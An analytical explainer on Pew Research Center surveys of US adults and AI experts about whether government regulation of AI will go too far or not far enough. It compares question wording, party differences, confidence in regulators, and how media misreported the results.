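# US worry that government regulation of AI will be too lax: what the Pew surveys show

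## What Pew asked in 2023 and 2024, and how to compare the answers

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, has twice asked US adults whether they worry more that government will go too far in regulating artificial intelligence (AI) or that it will not go far enough. In July 2023 Pew asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT, and in August 2024 it asked about AI in general. "Not far enough" was the more common answer both times. In 2024 a majority of each party's supporters gave that answer, as did a majority of AI experts in a separate survey.

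In 2024, 58% of respondents said their greater concern was that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Another 21% worried more that it would go too far, and 21% were not sure. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported these results on April 3, 2025, but Pew collected the answers on August 12–18, 2024, before that year's presidential election. It is more accurate to date the opinions to August 2024, because the question was about what the government would do and respondents did not yet know who would lead it.

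### The panel behind both surveys

Both sets of answers come from the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom Pew surveys repeatedly. To recruit members, Pew writes to a random sample of home addresses from the Postal Service's delivery list. It asks the adult in each household with the next birthday to fill in a first survey and then join the panel. Pew recruited members who joined before August 2018 through random telephone calls. According to *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022), the address list may cover as much as 98% of the population, though some studies suggest a figure in the low 90s. Pew gives people without internet access a tablet and a connection. It conducted all the 2023 interviews online, but by August 2024 it was also conducting some by phone.

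Random invitations do not guarantee a representative sample, because most people turn them down. Rainie and colleagues report that 89% of the panel members Pew approached for a November 2021 survey answered it, but the response rate is 3% when the calculation also includes everyone who ignored the first letter, declined to join or later dropped out.

Pew weights the responses to correct this imbalance. A respondent from an underrepresented group counts for more than one person, and a respondent from an overrepresented group counts for less. Pew adjusts the weights until the sample matches outside figures on age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, party affiliation, religion, internet use and several other traits. This works to the extent that those traits track opinions about AI. If people who agree to join a panel think differently from others of the same age, education and party, weighting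 doesn't remove the difference.

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. For the 5,410 adults surveyed in August 2024, it was ±1.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. If Pew drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a figure within 1.6 points of the one it would get by interviewing everybody. So the 58% represents roughly 56% to 60%. A pure random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.3 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,410)), but Pew's is larger because it accounts for the precision lost to uneven weights. It does not account for the effects of question wording or answer options, which are the main difficulty in comparing Pew's two surveys.

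To see them, readers need the topline, the document in which a pollster prints each question's exact wording and the percentage giving each answer. A topline also states the base, the group of people from which a percentage is calculated. Bases are easy to misreport, even for the pollster. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT*, the August 2023 write-up of the first survey, included a chart that gave the base for the regulation question as employed adults. The actual base was adults who had heard of ChatGPT, and Pew corrected the chart that October.

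### The two questions side by side

The wording and results below come from two Pew Research Center toplines, *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023) and *American Trends Panel Wave 152*.

| | July 17–23, 2023 | August 12–18, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who got the question | 3,813 of 5,057 respondents: those who had heard a lot or a little about ChatGPT | All 5,410 respondents |
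| Opening words | "As chatbots like ChatGPT become more widespread" | "Thinking about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States" |
| Question | "which is your greater concern?" | "are you more concerned that the U.S. government will…" |
| Too far | "Government will go too far regulating their use": 31% | "Go too far regulating its use": 21% |
| Not far enough | "Government will not go far enough regulating their use": 67% | "Not go far enough regulating its use": 58% |
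| Not sure | Not offered | 21% |
| No answer | 2% | Under 1% |

Three of the differences are large. In 2023, Pew asked about chatbots, and only asked people who had heard of one product. Those respondents had to pick a side or skip the question. In 2024, Pew asked every adult in the sample about AI as a whole and let them say they were not sure.

The questions also differ in smaller ways. In 2023, "government" could have meant federal government, state government or both, while in 2024 Pew specified the U.S. government. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* calls for rotating the two main answers and keeping "not sure" at the bottom, after a blank line. Phone interviewers read it out as a last choice ("Or are you not sure?"). Rotation guards against some people's tendency to favor whichever answer comes first. The 2023 topline has no such instruction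 beside the chatbot question, so Pew may not have rotated the answers that year.

Earlier questions in each survey may also have affected the answers. Before the regulation question, respondents in 2024 had rated their concern about seven possible problems with AI, including impersonation, misuse of personal information and job loss. They had also judged how likely AI was to cause major harm to humans within 20 years. Answering these questions may have made them more likely to worry about weak regulation. But the 2023 question also followed several others about AI, on how chatbots would affect jobs, and the results don't show how much the order mattered in either survey.

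### Three ways to compare the years

In the raw figures, the "not far enough" share fell 9 points, from 67% to 58%. Sampling error does not explain a drop that large. The margin of error was ±1.7 points for the whole 2023 sample and roughly ±2 for the 3,813 people who were asked the question.

The 9-point drop doesn't reliably show that Americans became less worried about weak regulation. The share answering "too far" also fell, from 31% to 21%, though it should have risen if people had simply changed sides. The 2024 survey had a wider base and offered an extra answer, which a fifth of respondents chose. These changes probably affected the results.

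A second approach drops everyone who did not pick a side:

- 2023: 67 / (67 + 31) = 67 / 98, or 68%
- 2024: 58 / (58 + 21) = 58 / 79, or 73%

With the "not sure" answers excluded, the share rises by 5 points, from 68% in 2023 to 73% in 2024. This comparison is fairer in one respect, since both percentages describe people who chose between the same two worries. But it assumes that the unsure would have split like everyone else if Pew had made them choose. The 2023 survey had no "not sure" option and only 2% left the question blank, so the 68% presumably includes many people with no firm view, while the 73% excludes those who said they were unsure.

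If Pew had not offered "not sure" in 2024, and the 21% who chose it had split evenly between the other two answers, "not far enough" would have come to 58 + 10.5 = 68.5% and "too far" to 31.5%. Those figures are almost exactly the 2023 results, so the 5-point rise would disappear. The even split is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one for people who said they weren't sure.

The third calculation puts both years on the base of all adults. In July 2023, 27% of adults had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT, according to a trend table in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the topline of a later survey, so 73% had heard of it. (The raw counts, 3,813 out of 5,057, give 75%; weighting accounts for the difference.) Since 67% of that 73% chose "not far enough", they made up 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%, of all adults. The share therefore rose 9 points to 58% in 2024,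 whereas the raw figures show a 9-point fall from 67%. The "too far" share of all adults barely changed, from about 23% to 21%.

In 2023, 49% of US adults had heard of ChatGPT and said they worried more about too little regulation of chatbots. This is a minimum for the share of Americans who held the worry, because it treats the 27% whom Pew did not ask as if none of them shared it. If all of them had, the figure would have been 76%. The 2023 share would have matched the 58% of 2024 if about a third of them had answered "not far enough". When Pew asked everybody in 2024, well over half gave that answer, though the question had a different subject and offered an extra answer. So it would be rash to treat the 9-point rise as real.

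An analyst with the individual responses could make the bases of the two surveys much closer. The 2024 survey also recorded how much people had heard about chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, so the analyst could recompute the regulation answers for only the 4,035 respondents who had heard at least a little. This would not fix the difference in the "not sure" option or the change of subject, which is the hardest of the three problems. Respondents in August 2024 had just answered questions about software that decides who gets a loan or parole, and worry about the regulation of that software is different from worry about the regulation of chatbots.

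A broader Pew question gives indirect evidence on whether opinion was shifting. Pew asked all respondents whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited, in both early August 2023, about two weeks after the chatbot survey, and August 2024. The share more concerned than excited barely changed, from 52% to 51%. Views on regulation could still have changed separately, but these results don't suggest a sharp change in either direction.

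In both years, people who worried about too little regulation outnumbered those who worried about too much by more than two to one in all three calculations. The evidence for this lead is much stronger than the evidence for a change over time. It is safe to say that majorities or near-majorities in both surveys worried about too little regulation, but not that the share has risen or fallen since 2023.

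### The 2021 questions on single technologies

In November 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Pew asked much the same question about six technologies, one at a time, for example: "If the use of driverless passenger vehicles becomes widespread, which is your greater concern?" It offered the same two answers it would use for chatbots in 2023, with no "not sure" option. Rainie and colleagues found opinion far more evenly divided than it would be on chatbots. The "not far enough" share was 55% for driverless cars, 53% for the programs social media companies use to find false information, 51% for facial recognition by police, 51% for editing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of disease, 50% for brain chips that speed up thinking, and 48% for robotic exoskeletons that help manual workers lift. For exoskeletons, 49% worried more about government going too far. Each respondent was asked about three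 of the six technologies, so the margin of error is about ±2.3 points. The jump to 67% for chatbots in 2023 is no better evidence of a trend than the later comparison, because the technologies differ and because in 2021 Pew did not first screen out people who had never heard of them. The survey is more useful for showing how people answer when "not sure" is missing. When asked whether widespread use of exoskeletons would be good or bad for society, 42% of respondents chose "not sure", but only 3% of the same people declined to pick a side when asked about regulating exoskeletons without that option. The 2023 chatbot figures therefore probably include many weakly held opinions.

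### Whether Pew has asked again

Repeating the 2024 question with the same wording and the same base of respondents would give the first real measure of change over time. As of early December 2026, Pew does not appear to have published a repeat.

The survey behind *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) was the most likely place for Pew Research Center to repeat its question about lax AI regulation. Pew surveyed 5,119 members of its panel on February 17–23, 2026, and reported the results that June. The report's topline does not contain the question, but it does contain the one that came right after it in 2024, on how much confidence people have in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Immediately above that item, Pew notes that it has held additional questions, which is the usual notice that a pollster is keeping some results for a later release.

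At least some of the held questions were about driverless cars. Programming notes elsewhere in the same topline refer to an omitted item coded DCARS_COMF, which evidently concerns comfort with driverless cars. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) came out two weeks later and drew on the same February survey. The line about held questions falls where the "too far or not far enough" question stood in 2024, which suggests that the regulation question may also have been held, but there is no direct evidence that it was.

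Pew surveyed the panel about AI again on June 22–28, 2026, with 3,488 adults. It reported from that survey that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, nearly the same as in 2023 and 2024. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), released in October, covers medical uses, and its key takeaways do not address whether government regulation will go too far or fall short. Pew may yet publish more from either survey, but for now its latest national figure on that question is the 58% from August 2024.

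## How Republicans and Democrats differ, and what has shifted since 2024

In both 2023 and 2024, majorities of both parties' supporters worried more that government regulation would not go far enough, and Democrats were more likely to say so each time. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party.) Pew Research Center (2023) found that in July 2023, among people who had heard of ChatGPT, 75% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans had this worry about the regulation of chatbots. In August 2024, when the question covered AI in general, the shares were 64% and 55%, according to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). The gap between the parties went from 16 points to 9.

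### Whether the parties moved closer together

Pew did not publish margins of error for the parties in either survey, but it did for groups of about the same size. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2023) gives ±2.8 points for a random half of the people who had heard of ChatGPT. The topline from Pew Research Center (2023) shows that each party made up a little under half of that survey's full sample. For 2024, McClain and colleagues give ±2.3 points for men and ±2.1 for women, so ±2.3 is a reasonable guess for each party.

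To get the margin for a difference between two groups, square each group's margin, add the squares and take the square root:

- 2023 gap: 16 points, ± √(2.8² + 2.8²) = ±4.0
- 2024 gap: 9 points, ± √(2.3² + 2.3²) = ±3.3
- Change in the gap: 7 points, ± √(2.8² + 2.8² + 2.3² + 2.3²) = ±5.1

The narrowing is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Pew rounds its percentages to whole numbers, so the unrounded change could be as small as 5 points. Most of the narrowing came from Democrats, whose "not far enough" share fell 11 points. The Republican share fell 4 points, which is close to what chance alone could produce.

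Even so, the narrower gap isn't good evidence that the parties' opinions converged, because Pew added a "not sure" option in 2024, which tends to shrink gaps. Suppose 21% of each party's respondents had chosen that option in 2023, drawn proportionally from the other two answers. The Democratic share would have dropped from 75% to about 59% and the Republican share from 59% to about 47%, shrinking the gap from 16 points to between 12 and 13 without anyone changing their mind. That would account for about half of the narrowing, and the remaining 3 to 4 points are within the margin of error. Pew also changed the question's subject from chatbots to AI, which could have affected the parties differently.

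Leaving out people who were unsure would make the comparison fairer, but the figures needed to do so exist only for 2023. That year, 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats worried more about government going too far in regulating AI, according to Governing (2023), a magazine about state and local government. Among those who picked a side, about 60% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said "not far enough", a gap of 15 points. For 2024, Pew's report gives no party breakdown of "too far" or "not sure". Its Appendix B splits several questions by gender, age and race, but not by party, and omits the regulation question.

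Those missing figures could change the conclusion. If 21% of each party's supporters were unsure in 2024, the "not far enough" shares among people who gave an opinion were 70% for Republicans and 81% for Democrats, a gap of 11 points. If instead 18% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats were unsure, the shares were 67% and 84%, a gap of 17 points, which is slightly wider than in 2023. Someone with Pew's individual responses could work out the real numbers. Without those numbers, we can say that Democrats were more worried than Republicans about weak regulation in both surveys, but not that the difference is shrinking.

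### Confidence in the government and in companies

Pew asked all respondents about their confidence in the government in August 2024 and again in February 2026, using the same wording and answer options. That makes this question a much better measure of change than the "not far enough" question. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), are the percentages with "not too much" confidence or none.

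| Little or no confidence in… | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **US government to regulate AI effectively** | | | |
| All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| **US companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | | | |
| All adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

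Low confidence in the government rose only 5 points nationally because the parties moved in opposite directions. Republicans had been 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence, but by 2026 Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to lack it. The national figure for companies didn't change, but a 12-point gap opened between the parties, which had been almost level.

These party shifts are too large to be explained by chance. For the 2026 survey, Pew Research Center published margins of error of ±2.3 points for Republicans and ±2.2 for Democrats, so a change since 2024 has a margin of a little over 3 points. Pew also adjusted its weighting between the surveys, and in 2026 it matched the sample to the 2024 presidential vote. That can change the mix of people within a party, but it is very unlikely to produce a 20-point shift.

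Among all adults, the share with no confidence at all in the government rose from 21% to 26%, while the share with "not too much" confidence stayed at 41%.

Between those two surveys, in March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the US, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 44% of Americans had at least some trust in the US, while 47% had little or none. The share with at least some trust was 54% among Republicans and 36% among Democrats.

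The March 2025 answers don't belong on the same trend line as the other two because the wording differed. That month, 38% of Republicans had little or no trust in the US, while 61% had little or no confidence in the US government 11 months later. Republicans may have lost trust in between, but the wording probably explains more of the gap. People may take "the U.S." to mean the country as a whole and feel better about it than about its government.

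### Whether answers follow the party in power

Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president in August 2024, and Donald Trump, a Republican, was president for the two later surveys. The obvious explanation for the reversal is that people trust the government to regulate AI when their own party runs it.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The parties moved in opposite directions, and something that affected all Americans in the same way, such as the spread of chatbots, would not by itself cause that. The timing also fits, since Republicans were already the more trusting party in March 2025, about nine weeks after Trump took office. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, far more than trusted the US, so they did not distrust every public body that might regulate it. A third of Republicans trusted the EU.

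The answers about companies complicate this. No election changed who runs the AI companies, yet confidence in them shifted in the same directions. For Republicans the two changes were nearly the same size: low confidence fell 9 points for the government and 7 for companies. They may simply have become more comfortable with AI in general. For Democrats, low confidence rose 20 points for the government and only 6 for companies, so most of their shift was specific to the government. The explanation by party in power is therefore stronger for Democrats than for Republicans. (It could still cover the companies in part, if people associate them with the administration.)

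Pew's broader question on concern and excitement about AI shows a similar shift. According to Anderson and Bishop, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%. Among Democrats it rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Democrats' loss of confidence in the government as a regulator probably depended on having a Republican president, but their unease about AI did not, since most of that increase came while Biden was in office.

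The presidency has changed hands only once since Pew first asked the confidence question, so nobody can check whether the pattern repeats. But the party in power is the most plausible explanation available for the pattern in answers to that question.

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI is a weak basis for predicting how people would answer the "not far enough" question today, because low confidence and worry about weak rules did not go together across the parties in 2024. Republicans had less confidence in the government than Democrats did (70% had little or none, against 54%), yet fewer of them worried that it would do too little. A person who doubts that the government can regulate AI effectively may expect it to do nothing or to write clumsy and excessive rules.

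A reasonable guess is that the share of Democrats who say "not far enough" has risen above 64%, since they now have less confidence in a government run by the other party. It is unclear whether the Republican share has risen or fallen. Some Republicans who feared overreach under Biden may have stopped worrying about it, which would raise the share more concerned about weak regulation. Others may now trust the administration to regulate as much as necessary, which would lower that share.

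### The Annenberg survey of 2026

The closest recent substitute is a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It covered a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult US citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, mostly online and with a few by phone, and had a margin of error of ±3.5 points. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% thought it had done too much. Democrats were the most likely to say "too little" (77%), followed by independents (72%) and Republicans (53%). Like Pew, Annenberg counted independents who lean toward a party with that party, so its "independents" are the small group who lean toward neither.

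The center described this as a majority of each group. That is true of the people it interviewed, but less certain for Republicans in general. Annenberg did not give a margin of error for Republicans, but if they made up about 45% of the sample (600 people), it was roughly ±5 points, and the true figure could be slightly under half. The 24-point difference between the parties is far too large to be chance.

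That difference is also much larger than the 9 points Pew found in 2024, but the two questions are too different for us to conclude that the gap widened after the White House changed hands. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done so far, while Pew asked what they feared it would do. Someone can believe that the government has done too little so far and still worry more that it will overreact later. Annenberg also offered the answer "about the right amount", which would suit people who approve of the current administration's approach, while Pew offered no similar option.

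Views about AI divided people at least as sharply as party did. Among those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country over the next ten years, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. The second figure is rough because only 7% of the sample (about 90 people) were that optimistic.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation divided the parties least, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying Harris would have done better. That gap of 65 points compares with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also drew the most "about the same" answers, with 24% overall and 22% in each party. Annenberg suggested that AI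 may still be too new as a political issue for the parties to have settled positions on it. But 65 points is a large gap, and a question that names two presidential candidates probably measures loyalty to them as much as any view about AI.

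## How to compare the public with AI experts

In 2024 Pew asked 1,013 AI experts in the United States the same regulation question it asked the public. Among the experts, 56% answered "not far enough", compared with 58% of the public. The two groups differ more in the complete results, from Pew Research Center's topline.

| More concerned that the US government will… | US adults | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
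| Go too far regulating AI | 21% | 28% |
| Not go far enough | 58% | 56% |
| Not sure | 21% | 16% |
| **"Not far enough" among those who picked a side** | **73%** | **67%** |

Experts were 7 points more likely than the public to worry about excessive regulation. If we exclude people who were unsure, 67% of experts (56 / (56 + 28)) worried that regulation would not go far enough, compared with 73% of the public. Splitting the unsure evenly between the two sides gives a smaller gap, with 64% for experts and 68.5% for the public.

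Differences in wording can't explain this gap, because Pew asked both groups the same question with the same three answers, after much the same earlier questions. Wording might, however, explain the change between Pew's 2023 and 2024 surveys. When comparing the public with experts, it is hard to know whom the 1,013 experts represent.

### The swapped figures in Pew's report

The text of Pew's report swaps the "not sure" figures for experts and the public. McClain and colleagues write that 21% of experts and 16% of US adults were uncertain, but the topline gives 16% for experts and 21% for adults. The topline must be right, because its figures add up to 100% for each group. With the text's figures, the answers would total 105% for experts (28 + 56 + 21) and 95% for the public (21 + 58 + 16).

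Pew had not corrected the web version of the chapter as of May 25, 2026, so anyone citing these figures should take them from the topline.

Even the correct figure, 16% unsure about regulation, is high for the experts. Only 6% of them were unsure whether AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years would be good or bad, so they were apparently more confident predicting AI's effect than what the government would do.

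### How Pew found the experts

There is no ready-made list of AI experts in the United States, so Pew built one. Its researchers chose 21 AI-related conferences from 2023 and 2024 and collected the names of everyone who had presented at them or published in their proceedings. The conferences included large academic meetings such as NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as well as trade events and meetings on ethics and government policy. The researchers removed people whose employer or email address placed them outside the country, checking LinkedIn profiles and personal websites in doubtful cases. They ended up with 8,377 names and found email addresses for 7,933 of them with help from an email finder service.

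Pew invited every expert it had an address for. The first 600 invitations, in mid-August 2024, produced very few completed surveys, so Pew paused until the academic year had started and rewrote the invitation. In September it tested whether a $25 gift card would increase responses, and it included the card when it launched the full survey on October 3. It sent three reminders before the survey closed on October 31. Most of the experts therefore probably answered in October, about two months after the public but before the presidential election.

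The online survey first asked whether people's work or research related to AI and whether they lived in the US. These questions screened out 29 people. McClain and colleagues report a response rate of 12%, based on the 1,013 people who finished and counting those without a known address as nonrespondents.

This method finds people who publish or speak about AI, not quite the group many readers will picture as "AI experts". Among the respondents, 66% worked at a college or university, 21% at a private company and only 2% in government. Four in ten were students at the time, 74% were men, and 79% were under 45. Most had a postgraduate education, and 82% had spent at least five years working on or studying AI, so the students weren't generally beginners.

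### How experts differ among themselves

Experts' confidence in AI companies varied with where they worked. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private firms.

The two groups were closer in their views of the government, with 56% of university experts and 48% of those at private firms having little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. McClain and colleagues describe these views as similar, which is reasonable because only about 210 of the respondents worked at private firms. With a group that small, an 8-point difference is about as large as chance alone could produce. The 21-point difference over companies is much too large to be explained by chance alone.

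Of all the experts, 53% had little or no confidence in the government as a regulator and 55% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 62% and 59% of the public. These figures understate the contrast because more of the public was unsure. At least some confidence in the government was reported by 43% of experts and 29% of the public.

Men's and women's views differed more among experts than among the public. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Women experts were also more likely than men to want greater control over how AI is used in their own lives (67% against 54%). University experts were more likely to want this than those at private firms (61% against 50%).

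Given these patterns, women and university researchers might be more likely to say "not far enough." Pew has not published the figures needed to test this; the report's Appendix B omits the regulation question for experts too.

### Why the answers are unweighted, and what ±3.1 points means

The expert survey's 12% response rate is not unusually low, since the public survey's rate, counted from recruitment onward, was 3%. The important difference is that Pew weights the public's answers to match outside figures, and no figures exist for what percentage of AI experts are women, students or company employees. Pew therefore counted each expert's answer equally, and it states that the results represent only the experts who responded.

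The mix of respondents can change a headline result. The survey included about three times as many university experts as company experts, so the overall share with little confidence in companies (55%) is close to the university figure (60%). If the two groups had been equal in size, the combined figure would have been about 50%, which is not a majority. The 56% majority who said "not far enough" might also disappear with equal groups, but we can't tell without a breakdown by employer.

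The topline gives a margin of error of ±3.1 points for the expert survey, which is the margin for a random sample of this size. Pew instead invited every expert it could reach, and some chose to answer. The margin would make sense if those who answered were no different from a random selection of the people on the list. It is still a good reason not to read anything into a gap as small as the one between 56% and 58%.

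The ±3.1-point margin of error doesn't account for how the 88% who didn't respond would have answered. If 46% of them had said "not far enough", the figure for the whole list would be 0.12 × 56 + 0.88 × 46, or about 47%, which is 9 points below the published figure and no longer a majority. There is no evidence that the nonrespondents differed this much, but the margin of error doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't cover experts who never appeared at any of the 21 conferences. Writing "56% of AI experts" instead of "56% of the AI experts Pew surveyed" therefore claims too much.

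### Why people so far apart on AI answer alike on regulation

The experts who responded were much more hopeful about AI than the public, so it is surprising that the two groups gave similar answers on regulation. The figures below come from McClain and colleagues and the topline.

| | US adults | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to affect the US positively over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
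| Expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them | 24% | 76% |
| Think it extremely or very likely that AI will cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The most likely explanation is that the groups disagree mainly about AI's benefits, while regulation mostly addresses its harms. Experts were far less worried than the public about jobs, but just as worried about bias and inaccurate information. Bao (2022) found a similar pattern in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of US-based scientists who had published on AI. They perceived about as much risk as the public but more benefit.

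*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also found experts more positive about AI than the public. In its survey of 4,260 AI researchers from around the world, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public in the United Kingdom. Yet when the two groups picked from a list of possible harms, they had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

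A person can be optimistic about AI and still worry that regulation will be too weak. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, and 56% worried more about too little regulation than about too much. These shares add up to 132%, so at least 32% of the experts held both views.

Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts, chosen for a mix of backgrounds rather than to be representative. One expert at a nonprofit wanted "limited regulations so that we can innovate and we can compete", but thought it "wild" to have no guardrails. A university expert had watched congressional hearings on AI and concluded that the lawmakers "don't understand it at all", but still considered regulation very important.

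Knowledge of AI may also help explain why experts and the public answer alike. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion, found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a high risk and among people who knew more about it. Experts worry less than the public about major harm but know far more about AI, so the two tendencies could roughly cancel out. This is speculative, since a pattern among ordinary citizens may not hold for specialists. The study also found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in technology firms, which counts against the explanation that experts and the public answer alike because both distrust the companies.

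The two groups may also agree less than they seem to, because Pew's question doesn't cover how much regulation would be enough. An expert who wants a few light rules and expects none can give the same answer as someone who wants AI banned from schools and hospitals.

### Other surveys of AI experts

Nobody appears to have asked AI experts Pew's question again in 2025 or 2026. The most similar surveys had a different group of respondents, different questions, or both.

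*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the wording of a question matters. It surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults in May 2024, three months before Pew's survey of the public. It asked whether governments should now regulate AI systems that could have experiences of their own, such as pleasure or pain. Among the public, 66% agreed, while the researchers were almost evenly split, with 41% agreeing and 40% disagreeing.

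But large majorities of both groups rejected the idea that governments should *never* regulate these systems, including slightly more of the researchers (78%) than of the public (70%). The researchers seem to have objected more to acting immediately than to regulation itself. Both groups were asked about a hypothetical kind of AI that most respondents thought did not yet exist, so the results can't be generalized to all AI. Still, experts and the public differed by 25 points on regulating now, compared with 2 points on Pew's question about the greater worry.

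O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey later, but its data are no newer, since they collected the answers in June and July 2024. They emailed a random sample of people who had posted AI papers to an online repository, and 7.6% responded. Like Pew's experts, most respondents were men working at universities, but only a quarter worked in the United States.

The researchers could describe their biggest worry about AI in their own words, and about 4% mentioned regulation. That figure isn't comparable to Pew's 56%, because it combines people who feared too little regulation, too much, and the wrong kind. It also counts only those for whom regulation was a leading worry, whereas Pew asked everyone about it. The researchers did favor constraints on more specific points. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, and only a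 quarter would let companies train AI on any publicly available text or images.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report of the same survey's results by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, says that researchers and the British public differed over who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. Pew's question could not have detected this disagreement.

The most recent expert survey on AI governance covers foreign policy experts rather than AI experts. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 of them what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. This is a forecast about whether institutions can cope, so it is closer to Pew's question on confidence in the government than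 to its question on whether regulation will go too far or not far enough.

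## How far the answer shows support for stricter rules

Pew did not ask people whether they want more regulation, though several publications have reported its "not far enough" share as the share who do. Other pollsters have asked something closer to that, and their results are the best guide to what the worry means in practice.

### How others have misreported the figures

Bevan (2026) wrote in *To AI or Not To AI?*, on the polling site RealClearPolling, that 58% of Pew's 2024 respondents said the government had "not gone far enough" in regulating AI, while 21% said it had "gone too far". Pew had asked what people were concerned the government *would* do. Bevan's wording presents their answers as judgments of what the government had already done, so a reader could easily take the 58% as the share dissatisfied with its record.

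A more common mistake is to report worry about lax regulation as support for more regulation. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT’s Reach Limited Among U.S. Adults, Pew Research Shows* says in its opening summary that "67% want more government regulation of chatbots". The article later describes the question correctly, but then says that 75% of Democrats "favor more regulation". BABL AI's *Americans and AI Experts Split on Artificial Intelligence’s Future, Pew Study Finds* claims that the public and experts "overwhelmingly prefer stricter oversight". This also exaggerates the size of the majorities, which were 58% of the public and 56% of experts.

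Pew made the same mistake in its own report. McClain and colleagues wrote in bold that similar shares of the public and experts "want more control and regulation of AI". The claim about control is accurate, since 55% of the public and 57% of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. For the claim about regulation, they cite only the question about whether people worry more that the government will regulate AI too little or too much.

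Governing reported the 67% from 2023 as a share of "respondents — both Democrats and Republicans", without saying that Pew had asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT. Readers could also take the phrase to mean that 67% of each party gave this answer, but the share was well above that among Democrats and below it among Republicans.

### What the question measures

Pew asked which of two failures worried people more. The answer depends on both how much regulation a person wants and how much they expect. Someone who wants strict rules and is confident of getting them has little reason to worry that the government will fall short, so the "not far enough" share can exclude some supporters of strict regulation. It can also include people who are content with today's rules but fear that the government will repeal them.

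The answer also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who is slightly more worried about weak rules than heavy ones counts the same as someone who is very worried about weak rules. Pew didn't ask which rules people had in mind, either.

### Other pollsters find the same direction

Other pollsters, asking quite different questions, also find that far more people favor regulation than oppose it, which is the best reason to think the worry reflects a demand for rules.

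Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on live telephone interviews with 1,397 US adults on March 19–23, 2026, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points. In answer to a yes-or-no question, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, 13% said it was, and 13% gave no opinion. The poll's trend table shows that 69% said "not enough" in April 2025. If the earlier poll had a similar margin of error, the 5-point rise is only just larger than chance would usually produce.

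In September 2024, a month after Pew's survey, the polling company YouGov asked more directly about support for regulation. It found that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, according to a digest of polls by Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that favors regulation.

In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, 2026 (margin of error ±3 points), 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). This is weaker evidence of support for stricter rules than it looks, because someone who wants Congress to override strict state laws could also call the matter urgent.

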